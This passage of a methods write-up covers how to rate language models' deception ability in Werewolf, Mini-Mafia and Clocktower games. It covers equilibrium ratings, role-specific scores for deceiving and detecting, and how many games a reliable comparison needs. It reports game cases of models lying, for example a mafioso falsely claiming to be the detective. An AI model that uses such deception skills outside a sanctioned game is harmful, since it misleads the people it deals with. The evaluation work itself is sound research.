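All the methods so far rank the models on a single scale, which doesn't work when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A might tell bold lies that fool B but not C, which checks every claim, while C falls for B's quieter approach. If each wins 60% of its games against the next, Bradley–Terry gives all three the same rating and wrongly predicts 50% for every pairing.

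*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) introduced a multidimensional version of Elo for such cases. In its simplest form, each model has two extra numbers, a and b, and

log-odds that A beats B = A's rating − B's rating + (a_A × b_B − b_A × a_B)

The last term can favour A against B, B against C and C against A at once, but adding it means estimating three numbers for each model instead of one.

Luck also produces cycles. If three models are equally good and each pair plays an odd number of games, a quarter of all round robins will end in a cycle. An evaluator therefore needs many games per pairing before concluding that a cycle is real.

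Cycles make a ranking depend on which other models are in the pool. Suppose the leaderboard adds an exact copy of C. B beats C, so its average win rate rises to 53%, while A loses to C and drops to 47%. B moves into first place even though none of the models plays differently. Leaderboards often contain near-copies. Clocktower Radio, for example, lists five models twice, at different reasoning settings.

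### Equilibrium ratings

Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, developed ratings that copies can't change. They treat evaluation itself as a game. One player chooses a prompt, and two others each choose a language model to answer it. The players who choose models want theirs to give the better answer, and the player who chooses the prompt wants to separate the two models as clearly as possible. The researchers then look for an equilibrium among these choices, which may be random. The rating of a model is

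the result of choosing that model against the others' equilibrium choices − the result at equilibrium

A rating of zero means that choosing the model would be as good as the equilibrium, and a negative rating shows how much worse it would be. Unlike Elo, which measures how a model does on average, this rating measures how it does against the choices that matter at equilibrium.

A small Werewolf example shows the difference. One player chooses which model plays the wolves, and another chooses which model plays the villagers, either gullible X or careful Y.

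| Wolves | Win rate against X | Win rate against Y | Average | Equilibrium rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 60% | −20 points |
| B | 60% | 50% | 55% | 0 |

A is the better wolf on average, but a sensible opponent would always choose Y, and B is the best choice against Y. Adding two more copies of X to the leaderboard raises A's average to 75% and B's to only 57.5%, but doesn't change the equilibrium ratings.

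Liu and colleagues tested this with 17 language models and 500 prompts. Gemini 1.5 Pro started in first place. When they added 250 duplicate prompts chosen to make it look bad, its Elo rank fell sharply, but it stayed first by equilibrium rating even with 500 duplicates. Gemini 1.5 Pro also judged the answers, so its first place is weak evidence of its quality. Its stable equilibrium rank still shows that the method works as intended.

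In a separate simulation, developers who tried to raise their Elo ratings kept improving the skill that appeared most often in the prompts and neglected the others. Similarly, if most villagers on a leaderboard are gullible, developers could raise their ratings with models that tell crude lies.

A disadvantage is that a few match-ups can decide the ratings. In the Werewolf example, the order of A and B depends only on their games against Y. If each played ten of those, the 20-point gap has a standard error of about 21 points, and thousands of games against X wouldn't reduce that error. Liu and colleagues likewise found that a small set of prompts heavily influenced the models' ratings. A game can also have several equilibria that give different ratings, so the researchers had to develop a selection rule that copies don't affect.

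Equilibrium ratings also show which model to choose against opponents who choose well. A model's win rate against X may be more relevant if the concern is how easily it could fool the chatbots people actually use.

### Game Arena's Werewolf leaderboard

Google DeepMind and Kaggle also use game theory to rank models that play Werewolf. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues compared this approach with Elo and with OpenSkill, an open-source relative of TrueSkill. They rejected both for Werewolf because these ratings, like raw win rates, often reflect luck in which roles the models are assigned.

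Their method gives each model a net rating and divides it into contributions from the four roles: Werewolf, Villager, Seer and Doctor. Zero is the break-even point, whereas on Liu and colleagues' scale nothing rates above zero at an exact equilibrium. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest net ratings, with positive contributions from both the wolf side and the village side. GPT-5 mini was far below zero in every role.

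The leaderboard ranks models by net rating, but only the werewolf contribution bears directly on deception. The two Gemini models have positive contributions on both sides, which shows that they are good werewolves for this pool but not that they are the best.

The leaderboard that Kelly presented at the launch in February 2026 listed each model's rank, equilibrium rating and average cost per game, but no uncertainty, so readers couldn't tell whether the gap between the top two models was larger than chance would produce. The later analysis used 31,472 games, which should leave much less room for luck than Foaster's or Clocktower Radio's few dozen games per side. But if the equilibrium depends mainly on a few strong opponents, the number of games against those opponents matters more than the total.

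## Estimating deception, disclosure and detection separately in Mini-Mafia

Even a separate rating for the deceiver role covers everything a model does in that role, from choosing night kills to sacrificing a partner. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) removes most of those tasks by reducing Mafia to a single argument. In its game, Mini-Mafia, each model gets separate scores for lying as the mafioso, getting the truth across as the detective, and judging between the two as a villager.

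### One argument and one vote

The four players are a mafioso, a detective and two villagers. The game has one night, when the mafioso kills a randomly chosen villager and the detective always investigates the mafioso. The three survivors then hold two rounds of discussion in random order, with messages of at most 200 characters, and vote simultaneously to arrest someone. The town wins if they arrest the mafioso, and otherwise the mafia win.

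Fixing what happens at night removes lucky investigations and clever kills, so every game reaches the same position. The detective knows who the mafioso is, the mafioso doesn't know which of the others is the detective, and the villager knows only his own role. The detective should vote for the mafioso and the mafioso for the detective, which leaves the decision to the villager. If the villager picks between them at random, the mafia has a 50% chance of winning. The no-skill baseline, where the arrest is fully random, is 67%. The mafia won 35.4% of the games, so the discussion usually helped the villagers.

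In one game, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played the detective and immediately named the mafioso, played by DeepSeek V3.1. The mafioso replied that she was the real detective and had found the third player to be an innocent villager. The villager, another copy of DeepSeek, knew that she herself was innocent, so she believed the mafioso's claim and voted against the real detective. But knowing the villager was innocent was no evidence of being the detective, because the mafioso also knew that neither of the other players was mafia.

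### The formula

For a mafioso with deception score m, a detective with disclosure score d and a villager with detection score v,

log-odds of a mafia win = v × (m − d)

Role-specific Bradley–Terry ratings are added and subtracted, but here the villager's score, v, is a multiplier. A villager with a high v responds strongly to any difference between the two speakers, while one with a v near zero votes almost at random. The published win counts show this effect. The ten models won between 20% and 58% of their games as mafioso when GPT-4.1 Mini played both the detective and the villager, and a narrower 35% to 59% when Mistral 7B played those two roles.

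Costa and Vicente derive the formula from three axioms:

- The mafioso and detective matter only through the difference between their scores, m − d.
- If that difference is zero, the mafia win half the time.
- If v is zero, the mafia also win half the time.

Write x for m − d. Near zero, any smooth function of v and x is approximately

a + bv + cx + ev² + fvx + gx²

The second axiom requires the log-odds to be zero whenever x is zero, so a, b and e are zero. The third requires them to be zero whenever v is zero, so c and g are also zero. This leaves only fvx, and f can be set to 1 by choosing suitable units. The approximation omits further terms such as v²x and vx², which would also satisfy the axioms, so it is less reliable when v or x is large.

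### Fixing the scale and fitting the scores

As with role-specific ratings, adding the same number to every m and every d leaves the predictions unchanged. Doubling every m and d while halving every v also leaves them unchanged. Costa and Vicente therefore set the average m to zero and the average v to 1.

The researchers estimate the 30 scores with a Bayesian model, giving each score a normal prior centred on zero. They treat the number of mafia wins in each match-up as a binomial count, and a sampling program draws 4,000 sets of scores that are plausible given the prior and the results. The spread of the draws shows how uncertain each score is. The program ran twice from separate starts, and the two runs agreed closely. The researchers acknowledge that they set the scale once for all the draws instead of separately for each, so the spread slightly understates the uncertainty.

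### A prediction by hand

One consequence of the formula can be checked without fitting anything. Suppose GPT-4.1 Mini is the villager and Grok 3 Mini plays both the mafioso and the detective. Three other match-ups with the same villager are enough to predict the result:

- Grok as mafioso against a GPT-4.1 Mini detective won 47% of games.
- GPT-4.1 Mini as mafioso against a Grok detective won 21%.
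- GPT-4.1 Mini as mafioso against a GPT-4.1 Mini detective won 37%.

Adding the log-odds of the first two and subtracting those of the third cancels GPT-4.1 Mini's m and d and leaves Grok's:

−0.12 − 1.32 + 0.53 = −0.91

Log-odds of −0.91 correspond to a mafia win rate of 29%. The mafia won 32% of the actual games, a difference well within the error of counts based on 100 games each.

### Fourteen thousand games

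Ten models can fill three roles in 1,000 ways. Costa and Vicente tested 140 of these configurations, with 100 games each. In each configuration, one of five models (DeepSeek V3.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5 Mini, Grok 3 Mini or Mistral 7B) played at least two of the roles. Each of the ten models therefore played 500 games in each role, 100 with each of those five models filling the other two roles. The table gives their win rates, calculated from the published counts, with 95% margins for the mafioso role.

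| Model | Wins as mafioso | Wins as villager | Wins as detective |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 40% ± 4 | 71% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37% ± 4 | 72% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% ± 4 | 54% | 71% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 35% ± 4 | 84% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 33% ± 4 | 63% | 63% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 28% ± 4 | 58% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 27% ± 4 | 56% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 25% ± 4 | 59% | 68% |
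| Qwen2.5 7B | 21% ± 3 | 58% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% ± 3 | 56% | 23% |

Win rates and fitted scores rank the models similarly. The top four mafiosos are too close to separate. DeepSeek leads Grok by 4 points, with a standard error of 3. All four are clearly better than GPT-5 Mini and the models below it, while DeepSeek is the only model clearly better than Gemini. The 500 games per model are enough to identify a group of good deceivers, but not the best one. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

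The detection results are more surprising. Grok 3 Mini, a small and cheap model, was the best villager, with 85.7% accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 was the worst at 50.6%, about the same as guessing. In one game, the detective announced at once that Bob was the mafioso. Sonnet's villager questioned the early claim, then said she was leaning towards believing it, but voted against the detective, and the mafia won.

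Grok's lead is solid, since its villagers won 84% of their games against 72% for Opus, the next best. Sonnet's last place is less certain, because its 54% is only 2 points below Llama and Mistral. Costa and Vicente also name GPT-5 Mini as the best discloser, but its 74% is hardly different from Grok's 73% or Opus's 72%. Llama stands out as a poor detective. It never revealed its role in 69.9% of its games, whereas GPT-5 Mini revealed its role in the first round 99.8% of the time.

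### Predicting results the fit has not used

The formula has 28 free numbers (30 scores, less two for the conventions), so it could fit 140 results without being right. Costa and Vicente therefore divided the configurations into five groups of 28, fitted the scores to four groups and predicted the fifth, repeating this until they had predicted every group. They measured the error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted and actual win rates. The formula's error was 0.0073, which is 76.6% lower than a simple baseline's 0.0312.

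The paper describes the baseline as always predicting 50%, but on the published counts that prediction would score about 0.052. Predicting the average mafia win rate for every configuration would score 0.031, so this must be the baseline the paper used. It is harder to beat than 50%, so the mislabelling makes the formula look slightly worse than it is.

Even perfect predictions would score about 0.002, because a win rate based on 100 games varies by chance. The remaining 0.0053 corresponds to a typical error of about 7 percentage points per configuration. This error is good for so few numbers, but it is larger than the 4-point range of the top four mafiosos.

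### Speaking last and being called Bob

The mafia won 41.5% of games in which the mafioso spoke last and 32.4% of games in which the mafioso spoke earlier, a difference of 9 points. The difference from the mafia's overall win rate is smaller, at 6 points, because the overall rate includes the games in which the mafioso spoke last. Speaking last also helped detectives. The town won 71.7% of those games, compared with 64.6% overall. It made almost no difference when the villager spoke last.

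Because the software draws the order at random, these effects would typically shift a model's win rate by only about a quarter of a point over 500 games.

Names mattered less. Players called Bob won 56.0% of their games and players called Diana 53.8%, with Alice and Charlie in between. The 2.2-point gap has a standard error of 0.7, so it is probably real, although comparing the highest and lowest of four names exaggerates it. An earlier version of the paper also reported a mild advantage for male names of only 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. Costa and Vicente suggest accounting for names by adding a term for the mafioso's name to the log-odds.

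### When the detective stays silent

The largest prediction errors occur when the formula gives the mafia a high chance of winning. Costa and Vicente attribute this to the terms the approximation leaves out, which matter more when v × (m − d) is large.

Llama was the detective in five of the six configurations in which the mafia won more than 60% of games. With Llama as detective, the mafia won 72% of games when Grok played the other two roles and 74% when Mistral did. Yet Grok was a better mafioso than Mistral against all five pairs, and its villagers responded far more to differences between the speakers. By the formula, the mafia should therefore have won much more often with Grok in both roles. One likely reason it didn't is that a detective who never reveals himself gives the villager no claim to weigh, so the villager's sensitivity hardly matters.

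This case also shows that v isn't quite the ability to detect lies. If the mafioso is more convincing than the detective, the formula predicts that a villager with a high v will be fooled more often than one with a low v. The formula can't describe a villager who always recognised the truth, however badly the detective argued.

### The same model in two roles

Every mafioso in the table faced a detective and a villager played by the same model. If copies of a model persuade each other unusually easily, the town was stronger than a mixed one would be, and this might hurt some mafiosos more than others. Costa and Vicente accept that good predictions for the 140 configurations they tested don't establish that the formula works for the other 860, which include all 720 combinations of three different models.

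As a partial check, the hand calculation for Grok and GPT-4.1 Mini can be repeated with the published counts for 20 configurations in which one model plays both the mafioso and the detective and another plays the villager. On average, the mafia's win rate was about 6 points higher than predicted, with a standard error of about 2.6, which is suggestive but not conclusive. A villager may find it harder to choose between two speakers who write alike, in which case the pairing affects the result. The terms missing from the formula could also produce such a gap.

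### Another prompt, another ranking

The main prompt is about 800 words long and includes the rules and an instruction to win "whether through persuasion, deduction, deception, or careful timing". The researchers also tried a prompt of about a dozen words, which contained little more than the player's name, the other players' names and the fact that they were playing Mafia. Deception scores under the two prompts correlated at only 0.5 ± 0.2. Using the short prompt with eight rounds of discussion instead of two gave the same correlation with the original scores.

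A caption in an earlier version describes the rankings as "highly consistent", which is too strong for a correlation of 0.5. One set of scores explains only a quarter of the variation in the other, although luck in both sets lowers the correlation somewhat. Costa and Vicente more reasonably call the correlation moderate and point out that the prompt change was extreme. The short prompt also drops the explicit permission to deceive, so the scores may reflect the models' willingness to lie as well as their ability.

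In pilot runs, changing the temperature from the usual 0.7 to 0.5 or 0.9 made no statistically significant difference to win rates.

### What the deception score measures

The mafioso in Mini-Mafia usually speaks just after the detective has accused him, and he almost always accuses the detective in return. The deception score mainly measures how well a model makes this counter-accusation. A model could be excellent at that and still be poor at avoiding suspicion over several days, protecting a partner, or earning trust before it lies, as Astra's Demon did in Clocktower.

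The score also depends on some things other than deception. If a model doesn't answer in the required format, the software records silence or casts a random vote. In one game, Mistral's mafioso answered the accusation by describing a dream about a red rose and a moonlit grave. The villager distrusted the detective anyway and voted against him, so the mafioso would have won by doing the same. He voted against the villager instead, which produced a three-way tie, and the random draw eliminated the mafioso. The game counts as a mafia loss and lowers Mistral's m, even though the villager held the false belief the mafia needed to win.

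Separately recording whom the villager voted to arrest would correct this. Mirakhor (2026) goes further with AmongUs-X, a benchmark based on Among Us that covers 21 model families and more than 8,700 games. Mirakhor asks the agents what they believe at fixed points during meetings to find out whether a model that wins has deceived anyone.

### The second analysis

Costa and Vicente list five limitations: the fixed night, the four-player cast, the approximation's poor fit at large gaps, the sensitivity to prompts and the small number of models. In an appendix, they rank the models without the formula. For each of the five pairs that filled the other two roles, they measure how many standard deviations a model's win rate lies above or below the ten-model average, then average the five results. This produces nearly the same rankings as the fitted scores.

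The agreement is good evidence that the rankings aren't an artifact of the formula, which matters because the formula's axioms are assumptions. But the second analysis uses the same games, so it can't address the objections about pairing, prompts or the narrow kind of exchange.

It also handles insensitive villagers less well than the formula does. When Mistral played the detective and villager, the ten mafiosos' win rates varied so little that luck accounts for nearly two thirds of their variance. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges those small differences, and the average then gives them as much weight as the differences against GPT-4.1 Mini, where luck accounts for less than a sixth of the variance. The formula gives Mistral's villager a low v, so those games have less influence on the deception scores.

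## How many games a comparison needs

Even with 500 games per role, Mini-Mafia couldn't separate its four best mafiosos, whose win rates were within 4 points of one another. An evaluator can calculate beforehand how many games a comparison needs, which depends mostly on how small a difference they want to detect.

### Two win rates

Suppose models A and B each play n independent games as the deceiver against the same opponents, and their true win rates are p₁ and p₂. The difference between their measured win rates then has a standard error of

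SE = √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n )

A test at 5% significance declares a difference only if the measured gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors, so it wrongly separates two equal models 5% of the time. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured gap would fall short half the time and the test would miss it. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size if it exists. For 80% power, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting p₁ − p₂ equal to 2.80 × SE and solving for n gives

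n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For win rates of 40% and 50%, this is 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 games per model.

| True win rates | Difference in Elo points | Games per model for 80% power | Power with 100 games per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 70% | 218 | 40 | 99% |
| 40% and 60% | 141 | 95 | 82% |
| 40% and 50% | 70 | 385 | 30% |
| 40% and 45% | 36 | 1,531 | 11% |
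| 40% and 42% | 14 | 9,490 | 6% |

Halving the difference between two models roughly quadruples the number of games needed to detect it. Playing too few games also distorts the significant results. With 100 games per model and a true difference of 10 points, the measured difference has to reach about 14 points to be statistically significant, so every significant result in the right direction overstates the true difference.

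*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives a more general version of this formula for question-and-answer benchmarks. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. Detecting the same difference between deceivers, 40% against 43%, would take about 4,200 games each. The figure is higher because Miller's example assumes that the models' answers involve no randomness and that both models tend to get the same questions wrong.

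He also rearranges the formula to find the smallest difference that a fixed number of questions can reliably detect. *MINDGAMES* reports that the final stage of the MindGames competition required at least 50 games of Secret Mafia per agent. Since two of the six players are mafia, an agent with 50 games would have played mafia about 17 times. For two such agents, the smallest reliably detectable difference in mafia win rates is almost 50 percentage points.

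### Elo margins

If A beats B in a share p of n games, the log-odds of A winning have a standard error of about 1/√(np(1 − p)). One unit of log-odds is about 174 Elo points. Near even strength, √(p(1 − p)) is 1/2, so the 95% margin on the gap between the two models is

1.96 × 174 × 2/√n ≈ 680/√n Elo points

That is ±136 points after 25 games, ±68 after 100 and ±34 after 400.

The rule can be checked against Clocktower Radio's earlier standings, which list both margins and matches, with two games per match. GPT-5.2 (Medium) had played 164 games, for which the rule gives ±53, and its published margin was ±61. Grok 4.1 Fast, in its reasoning mode, had played 174, for which the rule gives ±52, and its published margin was ±46. The rule gives too small a margin for one-sided records. Kimi K2.6 had won about three quarters of its 68 games, and its margin was ±105, compared with ±82 under the rule.

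In Clocktower Radio's May standings, MiMo-V2.5-Pro led with 1737 ± 72 points, and GLM 5.1 was eighth with 1666 ± 66. The 71-point gap is smaller than the margin of error on that gap, about 98 points, so any of the top eight models could be the strongest.

### Games that share a seed, opponent or prompt

The formula assumes independent games. But if ten games start from the same seed, and that seed gives the wolves an unusually easy village, the wolves will tend to win all ten. The total number of wins then varies more than it would over ten unrelated games. Ten results have ten variances and 90 covariances (each pair counts twice), and if the correlation between results is ρ, each covariance is ρ times a variance. For groups of m games, the variance therefore grows by a factor of

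1 + (m − 1)ρ

With groups of ten games and a correlation of 0.1, the number of games needed rises by a factor of 1.9, from 385 to about 732. A correlation of that size is plausible. In the repeated Spyfall games, the choice of models explained roughly 40% of the variance, and everything held constant, including the models, explained 47%. The rest of the shared set-up therefore explained about 7 of the 60 percentage points that the choice of models left unexplained, a correlation of about 0.12.

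Large groups of correlated games are especially wasteful. If the results of games that share a seed have a correlation of 0.1, a thousand games from one seed provide about as much information as ten independent games. The same applies to a thousand games against one opponent or under one prompt, if the claim is meant to cover other opponents or prompts.

In an example from Miller, two models each answer 198 questions once, and the smallest reliably detectable difference between them is 13.2 points. Having the models answer each question ten times reduces it to 7.5 points. By the same formula, using those extra answers on new questions instead would reduce it to about 4.2 points.

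Evaluators who don't know the correlation can estimate the extra uncertainty from the results. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add the products of the deviations within each group to the usual variance:

SE² (clustered) = SE² (ordinary) + (1/n²) × sum over pairs in the same group of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ is the result of game i, s̄ is the average, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If games in a group tend to go the same way, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. An evaluator who ignored the grouping when planning the test would need about nine times as many questions to reach the planned precision.

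Using the same seed for paired games can also reduce the effect of luck. Since April 17, the two mirrored games in a Clocktower Radio match have shared a seed, so a set-up that favours evil helps each model once, and the bias partly cancels in their overall results. Because the paired games share a seed, an analysis should treat each match, rather than each game, as the independent unit.

### Ten models and 45 comparisons

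Ten models form 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, testing every pair at 5% significance would produce an average of 2.25 false differences, and the chance of at least one would be about 63%. A leaderboard of 39 equally good models has 741 pairs, and about 37 of them would appear different by chance.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. For 45 pairs, each test must meet a 0.11% threshold, which raises the required gap from 1.96 to 3.26 standard errors. The 7.85 in the formula becomes (3.26 + 0.84)², or 16.8, and the number of games rises from 385 to about 825. Tukey's method accounts for the overlap in models between pairs and requires slightly fewer games, about 785.

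An evaluator can avoid many of these extra games by deciding which claim to test before playing. A single comparison chosen in advance needs no correction. Comparing one model chosen in advance with each of the other nine takes about 640 games per model. But "GPT-6 Astra deceives better than Claude Opus 4.6" doesn't count as a single comparison if the evaluator picked those two models after seeing which models' results were far apart.

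### The winner's inflated lead

If you choose the top model after the games, its measured win rate will also tend to overstate its true one. Suppose ten models all have a true win rate of 40% as deceivers and play 100 games each. Each measured win rate has a standard error of 4.9 points, and the highest of the ten will on average be about 1.54 standard errors above the true rate, or about 47.5%. The gap between the top and bottom models will average about 15 points.

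*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen et al., 2026) measured this effect, known as the winner's curse, on public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on 500 software engineering tasks, two of 173 entries tied for first place with 79.2%. The paper estimates that luck inflated the top score by 0.9 points. Seven of the 13 increases in the record during 2025 were smaller than that. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

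To estimate the inflation, they repeatedly draw a random sample of about 270 of the 500 tasks, with replacement, and rank the models on it. Each time, they compare the winner's score on the sample with its score on all 500 tasks. The sample score is usually higher because it was used to pick the winner. They average the excess and scale it down because the full benchmark has more tasks than the sample.

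The same samples show how secure each rank is. The two leaders on SWE-bench Verified each finished first in only about 30% of them. Xu and colleagues put models in the same tier if their plausible ranks all include a common position, and the top tier contained 13 models.

The researchers tested their correction by ranking models on half of the tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The correction cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. The method needs changes for games because it assumes that every model attempts the same independent tasks, whereas models on a game leaderboard often face different opponents and seeds. An evaluator would have to resample whole groups of related games and refit the ratings each time.

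Xu and colleagues also calculate how large a benchmark must be to limit the inflation. For the ten equal deceivers, their rule gives about 1,400 games per model to keep the leader's average inflation below 2 points, and about 5,700 to keep it below 1 point. Testing the leader and its closest rivals in fresh games, as Heeb did with poker winners, takes fewer games.

### Stopping when the result looks good

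Checking the results repeatedly and stopping as soon as the difference is significant makes a false positive more likely, because each test is another chance for one to occur. If two models are equally good and an evaluator tests the difference after every 40 games up to 400, at least one of the ten tests will be significant about 19% of the time, compared with 5% for a single test. With no limit on the number of games, a false positive is eventually certain.

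The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, lets an evaluator check the results after every game without this problem. It compares two exact hypotheses, for example that A wins 50% of its games against B or that A wins 60%, when they take each side equally often. A win for A is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first, and a loss is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 times as likely. The evaluator starts at 1 and multiplies by 1.2 after each win and by 0.8 after each loss.

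For a 5% risk of a false positive and 80% power, the evaluator accepts that A is better if the product reaches 0.80/0.05 = 16, and that the models are even if it falls to 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. The test takes about 95 games on average if A really wins 60% and about 65 if the models are even. A one-sided test with a fixed number of games needs about 153 for the same error rates. If A wins 92% of its games, the product reaches 16 after about 19 games.

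Developers of chess engines use this test to decide whether to keep a change to their code. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* describes a generalised version for hypotheses that specify an engine's strength but leave other values unknown, such as how often games end in draws. The test fills in the unknown values with those that best fit the results. Its thresholds are in "normalized Elo", which divides a difference in strength by how much individual results vary. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, a guide for engine developers, counts results by pairs of games in which the engines swap sides, to avoid treating linked games as independent.

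The test needs fewer games when its hypotheses suit the expected gap. A user of the chess forum TalkChess ran the engine Komodo against a version of itself that searched one half-move less deeply, using Stockfish's thresholds of −1.5 and +4.5 Elo points. The test stopped only after 149 wins, 30 losses and 94 draws, a score about ten standard errors above even by an ordinary calculation. It took that long because a win is only slightly more likely for an engine that is 4.5 points better than for one that is 1.5 points worse, so each game barely changes the product. Linscott, in *sprt and margin of error*, replied that the thresholds were meant for small improvements and that someone expecting a gain of 60 or 70 points would choose different ones.

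Evaluators who can't say in advance when they will stop can use an anytime-valid test. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) defines this as a test whose false-positive rate stays within the limit no matter when testing stops, and notes that betting is a way to build one. For example, an evaluator could start with an imaginary $1 and bet a fifth of their current money on A before every game, at even odds. The money is multiplied by 1.2 after a win and by 0.8 after a loss, like the product in the sequential test. If the models are equal, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. An evaluator who reaches $20 can therefore reject equality at the 5% level, whatever their reason for stopping.

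*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) takes a Bayesian approach in which play stops once an estimate is precise enough. For instance, an evaluator could play until the 95% interval for a model's win rate is within 5 points on either side, which takes about 370 games at a win rate of 40%. The paper argues that Bayesian conclusions remain valid regardless of the stopping rule. That is true given the prior, but it doesn't limit how often equal models will appear different. An evaluator who stops as soon as model A is 97.5% likely to be better than model B will still produce many false positives. Stopping at a target precision is much safer, because the width of the interval hardly depends on which model is ahead.

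Stopping early tends to inflate the measured win rate, even when the test is valid, because it often happens after a lucky run. In the 50% against 60% example, a model that wins its first 16 games passes the test with a measured win rate of 100%. This result supports the claim that the model is better, but the evaluator needs more games to estimate by how much.

Sequential methods save the fewest games when two models are close in strength, which is when people most want an answer. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, warns that close models may need almost the full benchmark. Game Arena's current scheduler, described by Plomecka, Yan and colleagues in *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), keeps a pair's full quota of games until confidence in their order exceeds 95%, then gradually reduces the quota. Pairs within 40 Elo points used 95.6% of their maximum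 number of games, and pairs at least 500 points apart used 15.5%.

The researchers point out that this 95% is a signal for scheduling, not a calibrated probability. In their simulations, 99.87% of the pairs above this threshold were in the right order. But the simulated models' ratings had a standard deviation of 220 points, so most pairs were easy to order.

### Small samples

The usual 95% interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve. With few games, the approximation can fail badly. If a model wins 23 of 25 games, the interval runs from 81% to 103%. If it wins all 25, the standard error is zero, so the interval includes only 100% and shows no uncertainty.

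Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated benchmarks with known answers. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the data, also performed poorly. The Wilson interval did much better. For a win rate p over n games, with z = 1.96, it is

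[ p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

The Wilson score interval is centred closer to 50% than the observed win rate is, and it never extends below 0% or above 100%. For 23 wins in 25 games, the 95% interval runs from 75% to 98%.

A Bayesian interval is just as simple. If every win rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible beforehand, then after w wins and l losses the win rate follows a Beta(1 + w, 1 + l) distribution. For 23 wins and 2 losses, the middle 95% of this distribution runs from 75% to 97.6%, almost the same as the Wilson interval.

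The Bayesian method also gives the probability that one model is better than another. In Clocktower Radio's earlier standings, Kimi K2.6 had won 25 of 34 games as evil and GPT-5.2 (Medium) about 52 of 82. Drawing repeatedly from the two models' win-rate distributions and counting how often Kimi's is higher gives a probability of about 84%. This probability is easier to understand than a significance test, but it is probably too high, since Kimi was noticed because it topped the table. The calculation also assumes that win rates of 5%, 50% and 95% are equally plausible before any games are played. A prior based on the other models' results would pull Kimi's estimated win rate towards theirs and reduce the winner's curse.

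Bowyer and colleagues present their paper as a correction to advice like Miller's, but the two papers disagree less than its title suggests. Miller recommends the central limit theorem for evaluations with many questions, and the two papers' methods give nearly the same interval for 385 games at a win rate of 40%. The methods differ for the few dozen games per side on most Clocktower and Werewolf leaderboards, and when games come in groups. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, clustered standard errors were unreliable with small samples, and only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own success rate produced intervals of the right width.

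### The precision of Clocktower Bench

If six models had split Clocktower Bench's 386 games evenly, each pair would have met about 25 times. Suppose Astra beat Opus 4.6 in 23 of 25 games, which matches the 92% in Patel's article. The Wilson interval for that win rate is 75% to 98%, which corresponds to a lead of about 190 to 660 Elo points.

So 25 games would be more than enough to establish that Astra is the stronger Clocktower player. If it really wins 92% of the time, even ten games would have about an 82% chance of showing a significant difference. But the size of the lead would remain very uncertain after 25 games. It could plausibly be anywhere from 190 points, which means winning three games in four, to 660 points, which means winning about 44 in 45.

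The uncertainty is large because it depends mainly on the number of losses. If Astra had lost one game instead of two, its estimated lead would have been about 550 points instead of 424. Blanco gives GPT-5.4 a deficit of 580 points, which he translates into a 97% win rate for Astra against it. A model with that win rate would win all 25 games almost half the time, and a 25–0 record shows only that the lead is at least about 325 points.

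Results against shared opponents make the ratings more precise. If ten evenly matched models split the 386 games equally, a Bradley–Terry fit would give a margin of about ±105 points on the gap between any two. The real margins would be larger, because one-sided games give less information about the size of a gap and the extra rounds for newer models left fewer games for older ones. Astra's 430-point lead would still be well outside the margin. The 150-point gap between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 is less certain, which matters because Clocktower Radio ranks the two in the opposite order.

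The benchmark measures deception much less precisely than overall strength. With ten models, each would have played evil in about 39 games. Two models' evil win rates would then have to differ by about 31 points for the benchmark to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Grouping the models by company helps, but even with 150 evil games per company, the benchmark could reliably detect only a 16-point difference. Blanco's report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are nearly even as evil therefore doesn't rule out a sizeable difference between the companies, or an even larger one between Astra and Opus 4.6.

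### What close ranks cost

Patel's $20,000 comes to about $52 for each of the 386 ranked games. This is a rough figure because the money also covered building the benchmark and the price of a game depends on the models. The table uses it to estimate the cost of showing, with 80% power, that one model is stronger than another when they play each other and each plays both sides equally often.

| True gap in Elo points | Stronger model's win rate | Games | Cost at $52 per game |
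|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 76% | 33 | $1,700 |
| 100 | 64% | 103 | $5,400 |
| 50 | 57% | 387 | $20,000 |
| 25 | 54% | 1,524 | $79,000 |
| 10 | 51% | 9,482 | $490,000 |

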